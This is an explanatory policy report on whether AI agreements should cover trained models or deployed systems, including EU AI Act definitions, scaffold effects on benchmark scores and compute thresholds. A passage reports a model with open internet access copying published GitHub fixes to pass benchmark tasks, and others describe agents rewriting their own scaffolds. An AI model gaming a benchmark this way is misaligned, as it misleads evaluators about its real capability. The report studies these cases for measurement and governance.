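# Whether AI agreements should cover the trained model or the deployed system

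## What an AI model is and what a deployed system adds

The covered object of a law or treaty on artificial intelligence is the thing to which its duties or limits apply. Drafters have mostly chosen either the AI model or the AI system. An AI model is the product of training, and consists of a very large set of numbers and the specification for computing with them. An AI system is what people use, and consists of one or more models together with the software, settings and connections through which they receive inputs and return outputs.

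The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both models and systems, with separate duties for the suppliers of each. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, covers systems. The choice matters because models and systems can change independently. A firm can connect a finished model to a search engine or a factory controller without changing the model, and the resulting system can do things the model alone could not. An agreement that covers only models would not cover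 the new connection. An agreement that covers systems could, but someone would have to find those systems, and a single downloadable model can be used in thousands of them.

### What goes wrong when the object is unclear

Privacy regulators faced this problem early. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a study of the boundary between the two, reviews two of the regulators' cases.

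Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search engine from photographs collected from public websites. The engine used a trained recognition algorithm and a separate database of embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each face. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database but not to the algorithm, so Clearview could still sell the algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia concluded that the embeddings were biometric data, and Clearview lost the right to operate there. Differences in privacy law explain most of this disagreement, as Sun and colleagues concede, but the American settlement only makes sense if the algorithm and the database are separate objects.

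In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary stop to ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on people's personal data. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures and user controls, but the company never publicly clarified whether it had removed the personal data used in earlier training. The order therefore applied to the deployed system, although much of the complaint concerned the model. Because OpenAI supplied both, nobody had to decide who was responsible for fixing each. Sometimes the model and the system come from different suppliers. In 2025, for example, a Shanghai court convicted two app developers over how they had configured someone else's model.

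### From weights to a working agent

A language model continues text. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network, to improve the output. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. When someone types a question, software turns it into numbers. The model's architecture specifies the multiplications and additions that combine those numbers with the weights, and the calculation produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

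Developers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. The first and largest stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall it, as Bengio and colleagues note, and people can run it where nobody monitors them.

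On its own, such a model cannot open a file or recall last week's conversation. A scaffold, the software around the model, adds these abilities by running a loop. It gives the model a prompt that includes a list of tools, which are external functions such as search, code execution or control of a device. The model's output may contain a request, in an agreed format, to run one of them. The scaffold reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model produces only text, and the scaffold determines whether that text leads to an action such as deleting a database.

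Engineers also call this layer a harness. Some use "scaffold" for what they assemble beforehand, such as standing instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that then runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that this distinction does not hold in practice, because the software keeps reassembling the same material as it runs. A single term can therefore cover both.

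*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. A harness must have four things: the loop, an interface to tools, some way of managing what enters the limited text the model can work with, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Further training is not required, since a harness is "engineering around the model, not modification of it", and a good one can work with several different models. By this definition, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

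Integration goes beyond adding tools by connecting a model to an organisation's data, software, equipment and authority to act. Authority is the easiest of these to overlook because it can be granted without new code. For example, two purchasing agents with spending limits of €50 and €5 million may run identical software.

### Where the existing definitions come from

Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, intergovernmental organisations, standards bodies and NGOs. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The ratio is rough because the totals count some definitions twice and lean towards English-language sources. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as an essential part of a system, or define a special kind, such as the general-purpose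 model, without defining AI models in general.

Most of the official definitions trace back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD took its 2019 framework from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The international standards body ISO, the American standards agency NIST and the EU AI Act then drew on the OECD. Member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) explained it in a memorandum the following March. Under this definition, an AI system is machine-based, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.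 Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

That definition has changed only moderately since 2019, but the OECD has used the word "model" less consistently. In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's surroundings. In a self-driving car, it would have been something like the car's picture of the road, while a separate part, the "operational logic", turned radar readings into commands for the engine. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and put the label "AI model" where the operational logic had been, but its text still described a model as a representation. In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD called a model "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences", but also accepted representations, world models and input-output functions of almost any kind. It acknowledged that people interpret the word differently.

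Much of this drift comes from changes in the technology. In older designs, a model predicted what would happen and a separate component chose what to do. In a chatbot, the neural network does nearly all of both. Sun and colleagues point out that fine-tuning makes a language model a worse representation of its training text, since it produces far less offensive language than the text contained, yet nobody thinks it has become less of a model.

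This would not matter much in a set of voluntary principles, and the OECD said explicitly that its definition of an AI system does not address liability. The EU then had to base legal duties on terms that were not designed for that purpose.

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who traced the terms through the competing drafts of the AI Act, preferred to define a "foundation model" by its general-purpose capabilities, as measured by standardised evaluations. This definition is closer to what worries people than one based on composition. It also means deciding on testing conditions, because the same weights may score differently with tools than without them.

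### A test for what belongs to the model

Sun and colleagues define a model by what it is made of. They first offer a conceptual definition, in which a model forms the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. They do not recommend it for technical use, and an inspector examining a server would struggle to identify such a core. For practical use, they take three criteria from the 2024 memorandum: a part belongs to the model if the system needs it to make inferences, if it has parameters that change during training, and if those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduce these to two, so that a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

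Architecture needs an exception. Nobody trains it, but weights cannot compute anything without an exact specification of how to apply them, so it counts as part of the model. The resulting operational definitions, which cover only systems built on neural networks, are these:

- An AI model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the computational specification needed to run the parameters.
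- An AI system is one or more AI models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any additional components.

On this view a model is never a system by itself. Recital 97 of the AI Act takes the same position and gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. Lee Sharkey and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can also be a system, one with no other parts. The disagreement matters in practice when a model's weights are posted for download. Under the Act's view the file is a model, and no system exists until somebody adds a component such as an interface.

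The table applies the test to the parts that most working systems have.

| Part | What it is | Trained parameters? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers fixed by training | Yes | Model |
| Architecture | Exact specification of the computation | No | Model, by exception |
| Adapter | Small set of extra trained numbers attached to a frozen model | Yes | Model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation | No | System |
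| Temperature | Setting for how much chance enters the choice of text | No | System |
| Retrieval database | Documents the software searches for passages to add to the prompt | No | System, if built in |
| Rule-based filter | Fixed rules that block certain inputs or outputs | No | System |
| Trained filter | Classifier that does the same job | Yes | Unclear |
| Memory | Notes the scaffold saves and feeds back later | No | System |
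| Tools | Functions the model can call | Usually not | Open |

A user's question falls on neither side, and nor do the intermediate results of the calculation. Both are passing data.

The test is least intuitive for adapters. In low-rank adaptation, a common technique, a firm trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights file unchanged. Under the test, the model has still changed, because the add-on has trained parameters and does nothing by itself. Giving an unmodified model a browser and a company credit card does not change the model.

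Documents can be part of either the model or the system, depending on how they are used. If a hospital trains a model further on its treatment guidelines, the guidelines shape the model's parameters, so a dispute about them concerns the model. If the hospital instead puts the guidelines in a searchable database, the dispute concerns the system. An agent's memory is also part of the system. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the usual forms of memory as plain text files, searchable logs and small databases, none of which contains trained parameters. An agent with six months of notes may act quite differently from a fresh copy, and that difference comes entirely from the system.

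### Cases the test leaves open

Sun and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about filters. They say in one place that a filter may be part of the model if it has trained parameters, and in another that output filters and guardrails are system components. Their rule for counting models could resolve this. Some large models consist of many specialist sub-networks and a router that selects among them, and these count as one model because the pieces work together on a single inference and cannot do the job separately. A trained filter can do its job separately, so it looks more like a second, smaller model inside the same system.

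Many retrieval tools also contain a model under the trained-parameters test, because they use a small neural network to match questions to passages. Sun and colleagues hold that a retrieval component is not a model because it only fetches data, which is right for keyword search but not for these tools.

The most consequential gap concerns tools. Sun and colleagues count an agent's "tool-use mechanisms" among the components of a system, but list as unresolved whether the tools themselves belong to it. Practitioners mostly include them. GovTech's *Elements of agentic systems*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, lists the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory as the four components of an agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) likewise assigns tools and their descriptions to the harness. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what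 agentic AI is* is looser, describing agents as systems that act "using tools as needed", which could leave the tools outside the system.

Neither answer works for every tool. A code interpreter that runs on the same server as the scaffold is plainly part of the product. A commercial search engine is harder to classify, because counting it as part of the system would make its whole index part of every AI system that queries it. A workable rule might be to include the connection to a tool but not always the tool itself. The list of tools, the login credentials and the permissions are configuration, which is already part of the system under the operational definition, while a remote service run by someone else can count as environment. An inspector would then see which services the system can reach without having to inspect the services themselves. Sun and colleagues do not propose this rule,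 and none of the parts they test is a permission.

They raise the same doubt about retrieval data, which may be a company's own archive or the open web. They also ask whether swapping the activation functions, the simple formulas applied between layers of the network, creates a new model if no weights change. Architecture is part of the model, so the model has certainly changed, but the definitions do not settle whether it is now a different model.

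Some AI laboratories now use the word "system" where they used to say "model". OpenAI published a "model card", a document on a model's properties and risks, for GPT-3 in 2020, and switched to "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change in 2025 with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the old name for Gemini 3 Pro, though its model card describes product-level safety filtering. When a company says it is releasing a model, it often means the weights together with filters and instructions.

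### One model in five settings

A hypothetical case shows the difference between the trained model and the deployed system. A developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, which would take ten thousand chips about five weeks if each performed 10^15 operations per second, and publishes the weights. After that, nobody changes the weights or attaches an adapter. The checksum of the weights file, a short code that would change if a single digit in the file did, stays the same. Under the trained-parameters test, there is one model throughout, but the system is different at each step up to the fourth.

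1. A firm puts a chat interface in front of the model. People type questions and get text back.
2. An organisation adds keyword search over its internal documents. Answers can now draw on contracts, manuals and staff records that were never in the training data.
3. Engineers add code execution and links to external software, with a scaffold to run the loop. The system can write a program, run it, read the result and change records in other organisations' databases.
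4. The organisation connects live feeds from cameras, radar and other sensors, and gives the system authority to issue orders to people and machines.
5. A defence ministry takes the assembly from step 4 and uses it in its own operations. It adds no component, so only the user and the purpose are new.

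## How much capability tools and integration add to an unchanged model

To measure what a system adds to a model, researchers keep the weights fixed, change the software around them and run the same tasks again. Apart from chance, any difference in the score comes from the scaffold, the tools or the amount of computation the system is allowed to use. Much of this work uses programming tasks, because automated tests can check whether the code works.

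### Converting a gain into training compute

Five points on a mathematics test can represent a different amount of progress from five points on a coding test. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with compute C scores p* with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach p*, the gain is C′/C.

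Chain-of-thought prompting makes a good example because it leaves the weights alone. The prompt includes a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before answering. Google's PaLM models came in several sizes, and each size trained on 780 billion tokens (fragments of text). A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

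- PaLM with 62 billion parameters: 6 × (62×10^9) × (780×10^9) ≈ 2.9×10^23 FLOP
- PaLM with 540 billion parameters: 6 × (540×10^9) × (780×10^9) ≈ 2.5×10^24 FLOP

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Training took 2.9×10^23 operations for the smaller model and 2.5×10^24 for the larger one, so the prompt helped at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute. With the prompt, each answer took up to ten times as much computation.

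That factor probably would not hold for the hypothetical model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, since Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated the estimate with more recent models. If it did hold, a change of prompt would make the model solve school mathematics problems as well as one trained with about 2.6×10^26 FLOP, with no change to its training records.

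They assessed fourteen enhancements in this way. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Many of them don't count here, however, because they change the weights. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. But Toolformer's developers had fine-tuned it to call the tools, using about 0.1% of the original training compute, so it was a changed model under the trained-parameters test.

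A scaffold called LATS is a cleaner case. It has the model try out actions, such as testing code it has written, and search through possible next steps. GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with simple prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so by that estimate the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per problem.

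All of these figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't imply a gain on another. Toolformer got no better at translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

### One model, several scaffolds

Some of the largest recent differences come from CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must run the code and report a particular result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 39 of these tasks in two scaffolds, with the same reasoning setting in both. It solved 20 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 37 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

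The logs suggest why. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 almost always took its answer from text or data that the code produced. In CORE-Agent, it read the answer off a picture of a chart in 56% of runs, often after giving up on the original code, and such last resorts worked only about half the time. In one task, the links to the data led to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's published figures and submitted one from the wrong experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold replaced the broken links.

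Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold, more than it solved with Anthropic's own Claude Code. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 but the worst for GPT-5.4. An inspector who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as good as GPT-5.4 at this work. With OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, the inspector would find GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, at 84.6% to 82.1%, although GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in that test.

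Other comparisons found anything from almost no difference to a threefold one:

- *ISO-Bench* (2026) asks agents to speed up two programs that serve language models, vLLM and SGLang. The better scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed from one program to the other.
- *GameLogicBench* (2026) asks them to program the rules of video games.
- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used a simulated shop's customer service, with only 15 tasks.
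- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks in real software projects.
- Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks and then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds.

| Model | Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
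| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Bench | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Speeding up SGLang | 26.7% (Claude Code) | 80.0% (TRAE) | *ISO-Bench* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Speeding up vLLM | 28.2% (TRAE) | 46.2% (Claude Code) | *ISO-Bench* |
| GPT-4o | Customer service | 40.0% (ReAct) | 66.7% | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
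| Qwen-3.8-Max | Game logic | 26.4% | 44.4% | *GameLogicBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.9% (standard) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% (mini-swe-agent) | 96.6% (Pi) | Dan and colleagues |

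The last three rows deserve the most weight because each is based on 642 tasks, and 23 engineers had spent 404 hours checking for faulty ones. The customer-service gap is four tasks out of 15 and could be due to chance. However, two of the three models in the last rows solved more than 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so the choice of scaffold could make little difference to their scores.

Those three rows also provide little evidence of how much tools add to a model that can only produce text. The plainest scaffold in that test, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, but that is enough to read files, write programs and run them. The small gaps therefore show how little specialised editing and search tools add to a command line.

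Changing the scaffold often affects the tokens or money spent on a task more than the success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model stayed within eight percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which records accuracy and cost for models in several scaffolds, and found cases where a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to about two years of progress. It would also let someone with a fixed budget run about a hundred times as many agents.

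### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

AI systems can now do some of this engineering on their own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a command line and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. The weights stayed frozen throughout, and the system went through 80 rounds of the same steps:

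1. It picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions that scored well and had few successful descendants.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of that version's failures and proposed one improvement.
3. The agent wrote the improvement into its own code.
4. The system tested the new version on SWE-bench, an older set of software repair tasks, and kept it if it could still edit code.

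The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, less than 0.05% of the $50 million that Davidson and colleagues give for the computation behind GPT-4. The improvements were ordinary ones that let the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, try again after an empty answer and choose among several attempts.

The low starting point makes the result look better than it is. OpenHands, a hand-built scaffold, already scored 51.0% with the same version of Claude on the same 200 tasks, so the automated search had recovered what engineers already knew how to do. The search would still be useful to a group that has $22,000 but no such engineers.

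Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the finished scaffold with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. o3-mini had scored slightly higher than Claude in the original scaffold but scored far lower in the new one. A second run, on a benchmark called Polyglot, produced a scaffold that raised o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7% but added only about one point to each of two Claude models. Some scaffolds seem to fix a weakness that only one model has.

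In a later experiment, *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model studied its own failures and proposed small changes to its own scaffold, without an outside helper. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1% and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. The models never saw the logs of the tasks behind these scores, but the scores are probably still a little too high. The system accepted a change only if the score on those same tasks did not fall, which favors changes that scored well by chance.

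In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to improve other models' scaffolds. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote and tested 40 scaffolds for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that had to sort texts into categories. Average accuracy was 27.4% with almost no scaffold, 40.9% with the best earlier design and 48.6% with the new one. The gains varied widely between tasks. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions rose from 7% to 45%, while accuracy at predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction rose only from 12% to 14%. The scaffold saved labelled examples and showed the model some of them, which probably gave it the knowledge it needed for the legal task but not for the chemistry task.

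Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. So a model downloaded in 2025 can perform better in 2026 because another company's model has become good at writing scaffolds for it.

### More computation at the time of use

A system can also use more computation on each problem by reasoning for longer, running several copies of the model, or producing many answers and choosing one. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example in which a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second copy, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, and used about 200 times as much computation per problem. Under the trained-parameters test, the first model is unchanged, but the system now includes a second model.

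Recent results are less regular. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on 39 tasks at four levels of reasoning effort, and it scored 92.3%, 94.9%, 97.4% and 97.4%, a total rise of two tasks. They also let it run up to one, three, six or nine helper agents at once, and the scores of 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% show no trend.

More computation sometimes went with a lower score. On an earlier version of CORE-Bench, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 51.1% for $412, but at 42.2% for $510 with a high reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 28.9% to 33.3% at the high setting, but the cost doubled from $50 to $100. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run used 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. The agents in those failed runs had kept working without making progress rather than stopping too early.

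Extra attempts help most when the system can tell which attempt is right. In Nadgir and colleagues' comparison, each of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks was solved by at least one scaffold with GPT-5.4, and the same was true with Opus 4.5. With either model, a system that ran all the scaffolds and always picked the correct answer would therefore have scored 100%. Software often comes with tests that make this choice easy. When nobody can easily check an answer, extra attempts mostly add to the number of answers someone has to read.

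### Whether scaffolds matter less for newer models

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes about half the time. Critics had suspected that METR's simple scaffolds made models look weaker than they were, so METR compared its scaffolds with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5. The developers of Claude Code and Codex had tuned them for their own models.

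Neither product was clearly better than the alternative it was compared with. When METR randomly resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary figure.

METR also explains why its tests may be unfair to the commercial scaffolds. People normally use them interactively, but no user was present in the tests, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work. METR thinks better prompting could improve the results moderately.

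This is hard to reconcile with the gain of nearly ten points for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on SWE-Bench Pro. The difference in tasks may fully explain the discrepancy. But METR has also spent years building scaffolds that work, and the big gaps elsewhere tend to involve a scaffold that suits the model badly or one that its builders deliberately kept simple, as with the first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A decent scaffold can double the score a model gets with a poor one, but an expensive scaffold may add nothing further.

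*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, provides similar evidence. It collects published scores for fixing software bugs. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores between 23.2% and 38.8%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Opus range is narrower partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The best scaffold left about 20% fewer failures than the worst for GPT-4o, and about 16% fewer for Opus. The Opus scores also come from two different models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

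*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The prediction, registered in advance, was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, the most capable of the three Claude models gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. A model's family mattered more than its capability. A scaffold that divided the work among several agents beat a simple loop for the Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

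Some techniques work only with a strong model. Davidson and colleagues note that solved examples in the prompt helped early small models little but larger ones a lot, and that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped more as models grew. A regulator who found a scaffold useless on a small model would therefore learn little about how much it would help a large one.

Developers also train models to do things that once required a scaffold. Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique, and by 2022 researchers were fine-tuning models on reasoning the models had written themselves. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) rewrites successful runs from many scaffolds as demonstrations for a single general scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) develops the model and scaffold together, and warns that any gain measured with frozen weights applies only to that version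 of the model.

Commercial developers may be doing something similar. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own agent software than in a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also did better in Anthropic's software, by 10.6% and 8.6%, perhaps because their developers had trained them to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, though they cannot tell from their data whether it does.

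If developers commonly train scaffold techniques into new models, tests of the weights in a plain scaffold will capture more of what a system can do than they did in 2023. An agreement that covers models would also cover each technique once a developer trained it into a new model. It would not cover the technique before then, or its use with old weights that nobody retrains.

### Access and authority

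The tasks discussed so far are ones a model could attempt in any of the scaffolds, but some additions let a system do things that no model can do alone. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 project that connected GPT-4 to the web, to code execution and to a robot that handles liquids. After a single instruction to make a substance, the system looked up a method, wrote the code for the robot and carried out the synthesis. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined here because C′ is the training compute that a plain model would need to do as well, and no amount of training lets a model without a robot move a liquid.

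Dan and colleagues found another example by accident while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. One leading model had open internet access and copied published fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had depended on access to the published fixes. Dan and colleagues now cut off the network while the agent works, because copying a fix is cheating on a benchmark. But a company that wants its software fixed would want the system to look up the fix, so benchmark designers are removing some of the capability that integration provides.

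The value of a private database is even harder to measure because it depends on what the database contains. Two hospitals could run identical software and get very different results from their own records, which no public test includes. An agent's authority does not affect its scores, so the two purchasing agents with different spending limits would get the same result on every benchmark in the table above.

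Researchers can get a better estimate by testing the system at work. In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, five of them reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. But the study measured speed at a harmless task in a sealed environment, where the agent could run any code without asking permission. An employer would have to decide whether to allow that, and the decision would affect what the system could do more than most scaffolds do.

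### How far the weights predict the system

Two of these studies compared how much the model and the scaffold explain, and their results conflict. Dan and colleagues found that task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. After allowing for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more than models did.

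The two studies probably disagree because they used different data. Dan and colleagues compared three recent models in three general coding scaffolds that all work well. Gundlach and colleagues used a leaderboard with 18 models of various ages, where most scaffolds are specialised for one benchmark. As general scaffolds get better and more alike, the weights should become a better guide to the system's capability.

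How well a ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well rankings agree when only the scaffold changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It found 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. Knowing which model is better at using websites in one scaffold may therefore be almost no help in predicting which is better in another. The CORE-Bench figure seems too high, given that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 swapped places there.

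A model's programming score in one good general scaffold will usually be within about ten points of its score in another. Qwen-3.8-Max was an exception, though, with scores that differed by 18 points across Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, all established products. A low score in a single scaffold is much weaker evidence of what a model can do, because GPT-5.4 could have failed nearly half of CORE-Bench in one scaffold and still been able to solve almost all of it in another. Any duty to evaluate a model therefore has to specify which tools and scaffolds the test must include.

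Davidson and colleagues suggest applying protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one thought dangerous, as a safety buffer for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. This would help with the hypothetical model's chat window, document search and software tools, but not much with its fourth setting. The system's capabilities in that setting depend on which sensors it reads and which people and machines follow its orders, and the weights contain no information about either.

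## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply to the model itself. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The provider still has these duties when other firms build the model into products. Only the European Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

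### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many kinds of downstream system, however the provider supplies it. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The definition therefore includes integration only as something the model makes possible. A model can qualify before anyone has connected it to anything, and the connections people make later do not become part of the model.

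The article gives no measure of generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

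The figure derives from a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and their developers trained them on a large amount of data. Using the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with exactly a billion parameters would reach the threshold after this many tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

That is about 17 trillion tokens, more than 20 times what Google used for each PaLM model. The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and may use benchmarks later.

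Generality remains the legal test, so the compute threshold can misclassify models in either direction. The rules exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and cover an unusually versatile model even if its training took less than 10^23. None of the Commission's examples involves tools, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a small model that becomes versatile only inside a good scaffold.

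### When the stricter duties begin

The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk. Such risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard that rises as the leading models improve.

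A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts.

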